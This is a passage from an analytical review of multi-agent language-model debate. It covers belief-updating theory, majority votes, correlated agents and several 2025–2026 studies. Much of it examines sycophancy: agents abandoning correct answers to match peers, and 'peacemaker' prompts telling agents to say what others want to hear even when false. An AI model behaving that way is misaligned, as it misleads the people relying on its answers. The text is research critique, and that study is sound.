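Suppose every agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which gives a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. On average, three of the five answers should be right, so the expected new belief is (3+3)/(5+5) = 0.6. In a particular debate, the belief can rise as high as 8/10 if all five answers are right or fall as low as 3/10 if none are, but these movements cancel out on average.

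Choi and colleagues prove that when an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, that belief is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another. The researchers conclude that "majority vote does essentially all the work".

In a sparse layout, this condition can fail for individual agents. For example, four agents might form a ring, with each starting from counts of 1 and 1 and reading its own answer and those of its two neighbours. If only the first agent answers correctly, belief in the right answer becomes 2/5 for that agent and its neighbours, and 1/5 for the agent opposite. The opposite agent's belief is then expected to rise, because its neighbours' beliefs are higher. But the two neighbours' beliefs are expected to fall and the first agent's to stay the same, so the expected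 average over the ring remains 35%. Making the layout sparse therefore doesn't give this model a way to improve.

The second part of the theory is about the vote. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most likely wrong one. If agents answer independently and $N > K/\Delta^2$, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

$$e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\, -\, 1\right)^2}$$

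The bound requires the correct answer to be the most likely one, as in the earlier example of 40% against three wrong options at 20% each. In that example, the correct answer has a lead of 20 percentage points, and the bound applies only to groups of more than 100 agents. It guarantees at least 63% accuracy with 400 agents and 99% with 1,000. With five agents and four options, it applies only if the correct answer leads by at least 89 percentage points. The bound explains why voting works in very large groups, but the observed scores are better evidence about groups of five.

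### What the proof leaves out

The agents in this model count answers without weighing the reasons for them. A peer that found the exact step where the others went wrong counts the same as one that guessed. Because the model leaves out arguments, the theorem can't show that sound criticism is useless. Zhu and colleagues, who build on the model, acknowledge that it reduces belief updates to simple counting and ignores what an agent might work out by reflecting.

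Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add criticism to the update. After reading its peers, an agent forms its own judgment of their reasoning and adds further counts. Return to the agent with counts of 3 and 2, and suppose that its criticism is worth two extra counts. If it splits them in proportion to its current belief, 1.2 go to the right answer and its expected belief stays at 0.6. If its criticism is better than that and gives 1.6 to the right answer, its expected belief is

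$$\frac{3 + 3 + 1.6}{5 + 5 + 2} = 0.633$$

Criticism that favoured the wrong answer would lower the belief in the same way. Even good criticism helps less each round, because the total count grows and each new judgment moves the belief less. With this extension, the disagreement about debate can be tested by measuring whether agents judge better after reading the others than they did before. Liu and colleagues trained models to do this by rewarding correct answers they gave after reading two different solutions. The training improved debates, but it also improved the models' answers when they worked alone.

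Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. One condition is that a response strongly consistent with the truth raises the expected accuracy of the next round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a 2026 paper, presents this theorem alongside the one by Choi and colleagues. The two theorems reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other, because Hu and colleagues assume that right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, while Choi and colleagues assume that they are equally persuasive. Only experiments can show which assumption is closer to real debates.

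The martingale also depends on agents sampling their answers from their beliefs, so that an agent that is 80% sure of an answer still gives another one 20% of the time. If agents instead adopted the majority answer, as in the 60% example from the first section, each agent's accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3% in one round. The martingale would no longer hold, but the debate would still only be as accurate as the vote.

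The data only partly fit the theory. Choi and colleagues averaged the five agents' accuracy in each round and describe the result as essentially flat. For Qwen, average accuracy barely changed on HellaSwag, from 79.0% in round 1 to 78.7% in round 5, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

In round 1, the Qwen agents averaged 54.0% on arithmetic, but a single agent answering alone scored 81.4%. If round 1 is the first answer after reading peers' answers, as the paper's notation implies, accuracy had already dropped 27 points before the rounds in which it was supposedly flat. If round 1 is each agent's independent first answer, the average should be close to 81.4%. Either way, the arithmetic result doesn't support the claim that discussion leaves accuracy unchanged.

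They also tested this more directly on formal logic, using the sparse layout. They ran the next round of a debate five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy afterwards with the accuracy before. The difference was at most 2.3 points in all six comparisons, across three rounds and two models. This supports the martingale on one benchmark. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the martingale as a null hypothesis, the result to expect if agents merely mix their answers, and finds debates that depart from it.

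Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, edited the messages an agent received, leaving either a peer's final answer or its reasoning. They report that the reasoning had more influence than the answer alone, although the balance varied between models. Real agents therefore do more than count their peers' answers, but this doesn't show that they move towards the truth, because bad reasoning can be influential too.

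### How a vote can get worse while its voters don't

Even if discussion leaves each agent exactly as accurate as before, it can make the final vote less accurate. The five agents with counts of 3 and 2 show how. Before they read anything, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, they all share a new belief that depends on how many of the first answers were right:

| Right answers in round 0 | Probability | New belief in the right answer | Accuracy of the next vote |
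|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |

The new belief still averages 0.6 when weighted by probability, but the vote's average accuracy falls to 66.7%. Voting works by cancelling individual errors. After the discussion, an unlucky first round misleads all five agents together, so fewer of their errors cancel.

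Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, measure this loss of independence with the effective number of responses,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' responses. If the correlation is 0, five agents count as five. If it is 0.5, they count as 1.7, and no number of extra agents could bring the total above two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why adding voters eventually stops making a vote more reliable.

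Answers from copies of one model are correlated even before discussion, because the copies find the same questions hard. To isolate the effect of discussion, Batra and colleagues compared three debating agents with three agents that revised their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. They followed the debate procedure of Choi and colleagues and used three small open models, including the newer Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. After twelve rounds, the debating agents were together equivalent to roughly one independent voter, while the agents working alone kept much more of their independence.

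Debate was slightly more accurate than the independent vote, by about one percentage point with two of the models and by a smaller, inconclusive amount with the third. These figures cover only questions with fixed options, where debate had also done relatively well with Qwen2.5-7B. However, compared with working alone, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, so someone who trusts unanimous answers would be misled more often after a debate.

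### Protecting right answers during a debate

If discussion fails because gains and losses cancel, making losses rarer might improve a debate. Choi and colleagues tested two simple rules for this with Qwen2.5-7B. A conformist agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, while a follower agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. In two-round all-to-all debates, each version averaged 76.3%, compared with 73.3% for the plain debate and 76.9% for the independent vote.

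Both rules push agents towards the answer a vote would have chosen, so it makes sense that they came close to the vote's score without passing it. Most of the improvement was again in maths. In five-round debates, the follower rule raised the score on arithmetic from 67.0% to 90.0% and on GSM8K from 83.3% to 91.3%, while no other benchmark score changed by more than four points.

In a third version, an oracle, which is a program that knows the right answer, stopped agents from changing their answer once it was correct. Two-round debates in the sparse layout averaged 82.4%, up from 73.2%, and five-round all-to-all debates averaged 82.9%. Choi and colleagues present these scores as an upper bound on what could be gained by favouring correct answers, since the right answer isn't known in practice.

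The oracle's ceiling is too high because it also counts lucky guesses. An agent that flipped a coin on two-option questions would be right 87.5% of the time after two rounds, because it would get three tries and keep the first correct answer. So some of the gap between 73% and 82% comes from guesses that no realistic rule could tell apart from correct reasoning, rather than from knowledge that ordinary debates lose.

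### Adding confidence and more varied first answers

Giving more weight to confident agents is one realistic way to favour correct answers, provided that more confident answers are more often correct. Zhu and colleagues had each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10 and increased each answer's count in the model by the confidence attached to it. Suppose three of five answers are right and count double, while the two wrong ones count once. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one then moves to a belief of (3+6)/(5+8), or 69%, in the right answer. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises under this condition on confidence.

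Language models often express high confidence when they are wrong. To address this, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with rewards for answering correctly and for stating confidence that matched whether the answer was correct. They also sampled ten first answers and started the debate with five that included as many different answers as possible, instead of taking five at random.

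With both changes, five debating agents beat the independent vote on every benchmark tested. On GSM8K, Qwen's score rose from 90.8% to 93.2% and Llama's from 87.0% to 89.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training, Qwen's score rose from 33.5% to 36.1% and Llama's from 29.0% to 35.2%. Plain debate usually lost to the vote in the same experiments.

Training may have improved the agents' first answers, as it did for Liu and colleagues, so these gains can't all be credited to better discussion. The table of results has only one majority-vote baseline for each model and doesn't include a vote among the trained agents' own first answers. The gain on GPQA makes it less likely that the agents only learned the training benchmarks, but it could come from better discussion or better individual reasoning.

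Selecting varied first answers increased the share of questions on which at least one of the five agents started with the right answer, from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But it can also remove correct votes. If eight of ten samples are right and the other two give different wrong answers, five random samples contain four right answers on average, while a selection that includes both wrong answers has only three. In the counting model, the agents' average accuracy would then start at 60% instead of 80% and stay there.

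Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of different starting answers rises. This example gives reason to doubt that assumption. In their tests without confidence training, varied first answers beat the vote on most benchmarks but scored lower on the full MMLU exam, with 74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen and 68.7% against 71.1% for Llama. The method also samples ten answers while the vote counts five, so a vote over all ten would be a fairer comparison.

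*When Debate Helps* finds that debate gained more when the first answers included a correct one more often than the vote's score would suggest. This fits the argument for variety among agents. The paper's agents were versions of a model with slightly altered weights, so they differed more than ordinary copies do.

### Choosing which messages agents read

Nguyen and colleagues change only what agents read after their first answers. Before each new round, another language model reads all the responses and selects the ones that disagree most with each other and with the majority. Each agent receives the selected responses unchanged, along with the previous majority answer and a score for how uncertain each response was, based on the probabilities the model gave to the words in that response.

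In their illustration, two agents answer A and one answers B. The agents that chose A read only the argument for B, since another argument for A would be redundant. The agent that chose B reads everything. If B is right, the agents that chose A no longer see the wrong argument repeated alongside the right one. In the counting model, this changes the sample of answers that agents learn from, so the proof that beliefs stay level no longer applies. Beliefs won't necessarily rise, though, because the filter favours minority answers whether they are right or wrong.

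They tested four agents over two rounds, using six of the seven benchmarks from Choi and colleagues. The averages for the all-to-all layout were:

| Model | Independent vote (%) | Plain debate (%) | Filtered debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Filtered debate had the highest average with all four models. Plain debate beat voting with the smallest model, clearly lost to it with the 3B model, and came within about a point of it with the other two.

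Three things make the lead over voting less impressive. The debates used at least three times as many answers as the vote, plus the calls to the filter. Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of the two rounds for each debate, whereas the vote had only one result. Their scores also vary between runs. The layout can't affect an independent vote, because the agents don't read each other's answers, but the vote with Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 49.9% in the all-to-all table and 52.4% in the sparse one. That 2.5-point difference is about as large as the filter's lead with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and more than twice its lead with Falcon3-7B.

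It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from disagreement. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, plain debate scored 46.3% and filtered debate scored 79.7%. When the researchers set the filter to keep similar answers instead of opposing ones, the score was still 73.0%. Both filtered scores had margins of error between five and six points. Most of the 33-point gain therefore didn't require the filter to select opposing views.

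## Measuring sycophancy between debating agents

In the counting model from the previous section, agents follow popular answers because they treat every answer as evidence. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) instead blames many of debate's failures on sycophancy, which it defines as an agent neglecting its task for the sake of harmony. Debaters are supposed to keep an accurate position when others disagree, and judges are supposed to assess the answers without giving credit for confident or polished wording.

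Yao and colleagues measured two things: how split debates end, and how much an agent's messages look like copying.

### How split debates end

After each round, a group is in one of four states:

- Positive agreement: every agent gives the right answer.
- Negative agreement: every agent gives the same wrong answer.
- Positive disagreement: the agents disagree, and at least one is right.
- Negative disagreement: the agents disagree, and all of them are wrong.

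The disagreement collapse rate covers only debates that begin in positive disagreement. If $S$ debates begin that way and $C$ of them end in positive agreement, the rate is

$$\frac{S-C}{S}$$

Here are seven invented debates between three agents, where A is the right answer:

| Round 0 | Last round | Effect on the collapse rate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B | A A A | Success | Stays right |
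| A B B | A A A | Success | Wrong to right |
| A A B | B B B | Failure | Right to wrong |
| A A B | A A B | Failure | Stays right |
| A B B | B B B | Failure | Stays wrong |
| A A A | A A A | Not counted | Stays right |
| B B C | A A A | Not counted | Wrong to right |

Five debates began in positive disagreement and three of them failed, so the disagreement collapse rate is 60%. This rate makes discussion look more harmful than it was. The majority vote was right in four of the seven debates before discussion and in five afterwards, and discussion turned a right vote into a wrong one only once.

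The rate also counts unresolved disagreement as failure. If agents never changed their answers, every disagreement would remain unresolved and the rate would be 100%. A high rate alone therefore doesn't show that agents are sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues describe the second measure, the negative agreement rate, as how often an agent abandons a correct position during a disagreement, but their printed formula counts debates in positive disagreement that have no right answer left one round later. If A is right and the agents' answers change from A, A, B to A, B, B, the formula doesn't count the agent that abandoned A, because another agent still holds it. They may have calculated the version they describe in words. Neither version separates the influence of peers from the effect of asking again, which can be large. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that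 37% of GPT-4o's answers to disputed questions changed when agents reconsidered alone.

### Two models in groups of two and three

Yao and colleagues built their groups from Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. The agents debated for five rounds and had to keep each explanation under 100 words. They answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and the 1,221 questions in the CommonsenseQA validation set.

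Debates without a judge followed the procedure of Du and colleagues. In the other debates, the agents had the same prompts, but a Qwen3-32B judge read the discussion and had to choose one of their answers. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the disagreement collapse rate in brackets. "Single" is the accuracy of the best model in the group when it answers alone.

| Agents | MMLU-Pro: single | No judge | With judge | CommonsenseQA: single | No judge | With judge |
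|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 (62.7) | 71.1 (45.8) | 85.5 | 83.6 (81.7) | 86.7 (41.3) |
| 2 Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 (62.1) | 65.6 (36.8) | 85.0 | 83.7 (86.4) | 85.3 (41.2) |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 (55.3) | 72.3 (41.6) | 85.5 | 81.0 (80.4) | 86.5 (35.5) |
| 3 Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 (31.7) | 72.8 (36.4) | 85.5 | 85.6 (43.4) | 86.1 (50.0) |
| 3 Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 (36.6) | 66.3 (31.3) | 85.0 | 84.5 (49.4) | 85.4 (38.9) |
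| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 (27.5) | 74.2 (36.8) | 85.5 | 85.9 (43.3) | 86.7 (59.1) |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 (33.3) | 72.3 (51.3) | 85.5 | 84.9 (51.6) | 86.4 (50.0) |

Debate beat the single agent in all 14 comparisons with a judge, but in only seven of the 14 without one. The claim in the paper's abstract that sycophancy makes debate less accurate than a single agent therefore applies to only half of the comparisons without a judge.

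Two Llama agents had the worst collapse rate, 86.4%, on CommonsenseQA. Their accuracy was only 1.3 points below that of a single Llama, or 16 questions out of 1,221, so the rate probably comes from a small number of debates. There may have been 44 splits, since the rate to two decimals is 86.36%, which fits 38 failures out of 44. This would also fit the loss of 16 questions. Picking an agent at random from each split would give 22 right answers, which is 16 more than the six debates that ended in correct agreement, if only those counted as right. Yao and colleagues don't give the number of splits, and answers can change in other debates too, so 44 is a guess.

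That calculation also assumes that a debate still split at the end counts as wrong. Two agents that disagree have no majority, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for scoring them. This matters for their claim that larger groups are more resistant to sycophancy. On MMLU-Pro, adding a third Qwen agent raised accuracy from 66.6% to 72.1%, and adding a judge to the original two raised it to 71.1%. Either addition can break a tie, which may explain much of the improvement.

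In groups of three, the collapse rate and accuracy sometimes moved in the same direction. When two Qwens and a Llama debated CommonsenseQA questions, adding a judge raised the collapse rate from 43.3% to 59.1%, but accuracy also rose. This would be hard to explain if both collapse rates covered the same disagreements, because a correct two-to-one majority counts as a failure only in the debate without a judge. The rate with a judge may cover only disagreements still open when the judge decided, which would be fewer and harder.

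### The missing vote of three

Three Qwen agents debating for five rounds scored 5.6 points higher than one agent on MMLU-Pro, but they also produced at least 15 answers per question. Yao and colleagues didn't report the score for a majority vote over three independent answers, though they could have computed it from the agents' round-0 answers, which they needed to sort the debates into states.

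The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of what a vote could have added. In about 10% of the MMLU-Pro debates between two Qwens, one agent began with the right answer but the pair failed to agree on it. Since the collapse rate was 62.7%, about 16% of the debates must have begun with one agent right and the other wrong.

Suppose Qwen always gives the same answer to some questions and is right 70% of the time on each of the others. Two agents would split on 42% of these unstable questions, which would therefore have to make up about 38% of the test. Counting all wrong answers as one option, a majority vote of three agents would be right on 78.4% of the unstable questions, raising overall accuracy by 3.2 points. If Qwen were right only half the time on the unstable questions, the vote would add nothing. Voting could therefore account for more than half of the 5.6 points, or for none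 of them.

There is almost no gain to explain on CommonsenseQA, where three Qwen agents answered 1,045 questions correctly and a single agent answered 1,044.

Another experiment with the same model does compare debate with a majority vote. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-32B debated 200 MMLU-Pro questions on which the model readily changed its answer. A majority vote over their first answers was right 36.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the majority after three rounds of debate. However, the questions were unusual, and the debate used four times as many answers as the vote.

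### Scoring messages for sycophancy

To measure sycophancy more directly, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read transcripts and rate each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). An agent's sycophancy score is its average rating across peers and rounds.

Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the sycophancy score and the negative agreement rate had a correlation of 0.902, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. Yao and colleagues conclude that sycophancy causes disagreements to collapse. I don't think the correlation supports this, because the two measures overlap.

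As the rater, GPT-5-mini is prompted to look for signs that an agent changed its response to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that never changes its answer is very unlikely to get a high sycophancy score, and it also can't abandon a right answer. The sycophancy score and the rate of abandoning right answers therefore both go up when an agent switches more often, whatever its reasons.

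A rater that can't tell good reasons from bad ones can still produce scores that correlate perfectly with how often agents abandon right answers. If it gives 70 whenever an agent switches its answer and 10 whenever an agent keeps it, an agent that switches 20% of the time averages 22, and one that switches 60% of the time averages 46. The correlation is perfect if the same share of every agent's switches leads away from a right answer.

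GPT-5-mini is surely better than that, but the transcripts contain little evidence for it to use. In 100 words, an agent that understood a peer's argument can write nearly the same thing as one that merely copied it.

Differences between the groups could also explain the correlation, which comes from seven groups built from only two models. Llama agents had higher sycophancy scores than Qwen agents, and agents in pairs had higher scores than agents in threes. If Llama switches answers more often for any reason, or if an agent with no ally gives up its answer more easily, the groups will differ on both measures.

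Yao and colleagues also don't report checking GPT-5-mini's ratings against human ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), which studies sycophancy towards the user, reports such a check. Three people labelled each of 300 responses, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority label 81.5% of the time. The people agreed with each other only 75.2% of the time, so human labels for sycophancy are uncertain too.

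A model that rates how far agents agree can overstate their agreement. Qian compared agents' own labels for how far they agreed with a peer to an outside model's ratings, which were based only on the text of the replies. The outside model rated 19% to 28% of the replies that agents had labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement. A rater that mistakes politeness for agreement could easily overestimate sycophancy too.

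A simple extra test would be to score switches from wrong to right in the same way. If they scored equally high, the measure would mostly be detecting changes of answer rather than sycophancy. Choi, Zhu and Li, in *When Identity Skews Debate*, avoid ratings altogether by removing the labels that tell an agent which response is its own and which came from a peer. If agents then respond differently, the source of an answer was affecting them as well as its content. The paper reports that undue deference to peers is far more common than undue loyalty to the agent's own answer.

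### From troublemaker to peacemaker

Yao and colleagues also varied how agreeable the agents were, which is a better test of causation. They wrote eight system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before the debate. Level 1, the "troublemaker", instructs the agent to put accuracy first, even if this means disagreeing. The middle levels call for increasing support and encouragement. Level 8, the "peacemaker", instructs the agent to please the others and say what they want to hear, even when it is factually wrong.

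The CommonsenseQA experiments with pairs of agents covered every combination of nine settings, the eight persona levels and no persona. That makes 45 combinations for two copies of one model and 81 for a Qwen paired with a Llama, where it matters which model gets which persona.

| Pair | No persona (%) | Worst combination (%) | Best combination (%) | Single Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 83.62 | 81.98 | 83.87 | 85.50 |
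| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 81.00 | 78.95 | 82.06 | 85.50 |

Two Qwen peacemakers were the least accurate of the Qwen pairs, so making agents very agreeable lowers accuracy. But the drop was only 1.6 points, and some of it may come from the instruction to compromise on facts. Level 8 changes both the agent's manners and its commitment to accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The gains from personas are even smaller. The best persona combination for two Qwens answered three more questions correctly than the pair with no persona, and with 45 combinations to choose from, luck can easily produce a lead of three. The mixed pair gained 13 questions, but that was with the best of 81 combinations, and it still scored more than three points below a single Qwen.

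These results make it less likely that ordinary sycophancy caused most of the 81.7% collapse rate between two Qwen agents. If sycophancy were the main cause and the troublemaker prompt removed it, accuracy should have risen by more than three questions. But the prompt may have changed the agents' tone more than their willingness to switch answers, as Qian found with friendly and hostile instructions.

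*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) reports a similar weakness of such prompts. Agents in a simulated market proposed investment portfolios and revised them after criticism, while a program adjusted how agreeable their prompts told them to be. The adjustments had little practical effect because most of the convergence happened at the first revision, before the program could react. Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy scores were higher after the first round and recommend stopping after two or three rounds. The trading result suggests that stopping then may still be too late to keep the agents' positions apart.

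Yao and colleagues mainly advise mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. The best combinations generally had low average agreeableness but didn't consist only of troublemakers. In groups of two Qwens and one Llama on CommonsenseQA, one peacemaker with two troublemakers did best. This makes some sense, since a group can't agree on a minority's right answer unless someone changes their mind. But the mixed pair in the table did best with two troublemakers, so the advice doesn't hold across all of their own experiments. Personas mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points for a Qwen and a Llama.

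An earlier paper, *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), found that debate worked better when prompts told agents more strongly to agree. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, this improved performance by about 15% in Multi-Persona, the method with assigned sides from Liang and colleagues, and by about 5% in the open debate of Du and colleagues. Multi-Persona tells one agent to disagree, so asking for more agreement mostly corrects a problem that the method created. The best level of requested agreement probably depends on how much disagreement the rest of the prompt calls for.

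### Agreeable judges

Yao and colleagues gave the judge eight similar personas and the debaters none. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed around 86% to 87% at every level of sycophancy, whether the debaters were a Llama and a Qwen or a Llama and two Qwens. Results on MMLU-Pro were also fairly steady. They conclude that a judge's accuracy doesn't depend much on how sycophantic its prompt is.

This may reflect the judge's task more than its resistance to sycophancy. An instruction to please both debaters gives the judge no reason to choose one over the other when they disagree, and when they agree, it has only one answer to choose. A persona that favoured a particular debater, or the last one to speak, would be a harder test.

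The judges' sycophancy scores had a correlation of 0.639 with their collapse rates, but this measure is flawed because a judge's score could rise just because it followed its instructions. The judge had to choose one of the agents' answers and explain it only briefly, and GPT-5-mini was told to check whether the judge simply chose one of those answers without proper justification.

Judges improved accuracy, but with two or three Llama debaters, some of the improvement may come from the judge being a stronger model. The table compares these debates with a single Llama, although the judge was a Qwen. On both benchmarks, the Qwen judge was slightly less accurate after reading the Llamas' debate than Qwen was when answering alone.

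## Why agents abandon correct answers

An agent may abandon a correct answer during a debate to agree with its peers, or because a bad argument persuaded it. It may also have been unsure of its answer and changed it only because the program prompted it again. The sycophancy score of Yao and colleagues can't separate these causes, because it rises with any kind of switching. Other researchers have changed the debate by rewarding agents for correct answers or by removing their peers' messages.

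### Debates between stronger and weaker models

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into groups of three, in all ten possible combinations. Each group answered and debated 100 randomly chosen questions from CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K over two rounds of debate, and the researchers repeated this five times. The debate prompt followed that of Du and colleagues.

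GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model on its own, with 74.8% on CommonsenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. On the same benchmarks, Llama scored 57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral scored 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%. The table shows majority-vote accuracy in percent, first for the round-0 answers and then for the answers after the debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
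| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
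| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA, even though the debates produced nine answers per question and the first vote used only three. On average, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU and rose by 0.3 points on GSM8K. In many groups, accuracy kept falling as the debate went on, most clearly on CommonsenseQA and MMLU.

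Of the groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, the group with two Llamas and one Mistral did worst, losing 6.8 to 8.2 points on every task. Groups with two GPTs changed by at most 2.2 points, which is within the margins of error.

Ties may also affect some of these results. On MMLU, the group with one GPT, one Llama and one Mistral started at 57.8%, eight points below the group with one GPT and two Mistrals, even though Llama is stronger than Mistral. Three agents can easily give three different answers, and the paper's description of the vote includes no rule for that case. The three-model group's 5.6-point gain may come partly from having fewer ties after the debate.

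### An agent with no allies

Wynn and colleagues also tracked how individual agents changed their answers. Most agents that started with a wrong answer didn't correct it, and agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither peer shared it, which the researchers take as a sign of social influence.

However, agents can abandon correct answers more often when their peers disagree, even if the peers have no influence on them. Suppose three copies of a model are each right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 30% of the time on the hard half, and that in the next round they ignore each other and answer again from scratch. If an agent is right and both peers are wrong, the question is almost certainly hard, so the agent switches to a wrong answer 67% of the time. If all three are right, the question is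 probably easy, and the agent switches only 12% of the time. Measuring the peers' influence requires a comparison with agents that revise alone on the same questions, which this experiment did not include.

The pattern also differed between models and tasks. On GSM8K, the strongest model, GPT-4o-mini, and the weakest, Mistral, both abandoned correct answers much less often than Llama did, so a model's ability doesn't predict how often it will abandon them.

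### Rewarding correct answers

Wynn and colleagues tested for sycophancy by offering agents a reward for correct answers. They took the idea from political science research, which finds that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for correct ones. In a new system prompt, the researchers gave an agent one point for each answer that matched the truth and none otherwise, and told it to maximise its total. In the debate prompt, they asked the agent to analyse all the solutions and update its answer to maximise this total.

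The reward didn't significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, however many peers agreed with the agent, and in many cases these changes became more common. If agents had known the right answer and dropped it to be agreeable, the new prompt should have helped, so this is some evidence against sycophancy as the cause. The evidence is weak because the points were imaginary and an instruction may not be enough to change a habit learned in training.

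An agent whose only goal is a correct answer can also have good reason to follow its peers, as the two-option example in the first section showed, and rewarding correctness does not discourage this. Both versions of the debate prompt also asked for an "updated answer", which may itself encourage agents to change their answers.

### When most agents share a misconception

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), show mathematically how agents can follow a wrong majority without any wish to please. In their model, an agent first works out what idea lies behind a question and then answers according to that idea. They call the idea a concept, $\theta$. After reading question $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the agent gives each concept a weight proportional to

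$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Each response an agent reads multiplies the weight it gives to the concepts that would explain that response, so a repeated answer quickly outweighs everything else. Suppose an agent favours the right concept by 4 to 1, and a particular wrong answer is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. Each peer that gives this answer halves the odds in favour of the right concept. After two such peers the odds are even, and after four the agent favours the wrong concept by 4 to 1.

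The agent errs by treating the four answers as independent evidence. If the peers all learned the same error from their training data, their four answers are little more evidence than one, and the agent should still favour the right concept by about 2 to 1.

Estornell and Liu define a misconception as a wrong concept that, to a model, seems to fit more than half of the questions of a certain kind better than the right concept does. They prove that debate becomes less accurate as more agents share a misconception, and they doubt that adding other models helps much, since models are trained on similar data. If seven of eleven agents share a misconception, a majority vote before the debate already gives the wrong answer, and the debate may then lead the other four to abandon the right one.

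One experiment tested whether models follow the majority by showing a model eleven responses. Some argued for a randomly chosen target answer, and the rest argued for another random answer. The more responses supported the target, the more likely the model was to repeat it. This was true of GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The effect was weaker when a model saw only five responses, chosen for their variety.

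These models followed majorities whose answers were chosen without regard to whether they were correct. But the models could not have known that the responses were fabricated for the test, so it was reasonable to treat them as honest attempts. The test shows conformity, and it would show sycophancy only if the models had some reason to distrust the majority.

Estornell and Liu then combined three changes to debate. They kept the responses that differed most from each other, kept those most relevant to the question, and had a model list and correct the errors in each response. With six GPT-3.5 agents, accuracy rose from 74% to 79% on MMLU and from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. With six Mistral agents, accuracy rose one point on MMLU and fell one point on arithmetic. They compared their method with ordinary debate and a single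 agent, so the results don't show whether it would beat a majority vote. Correcting errors also takes extra model calls.

### Revising alone

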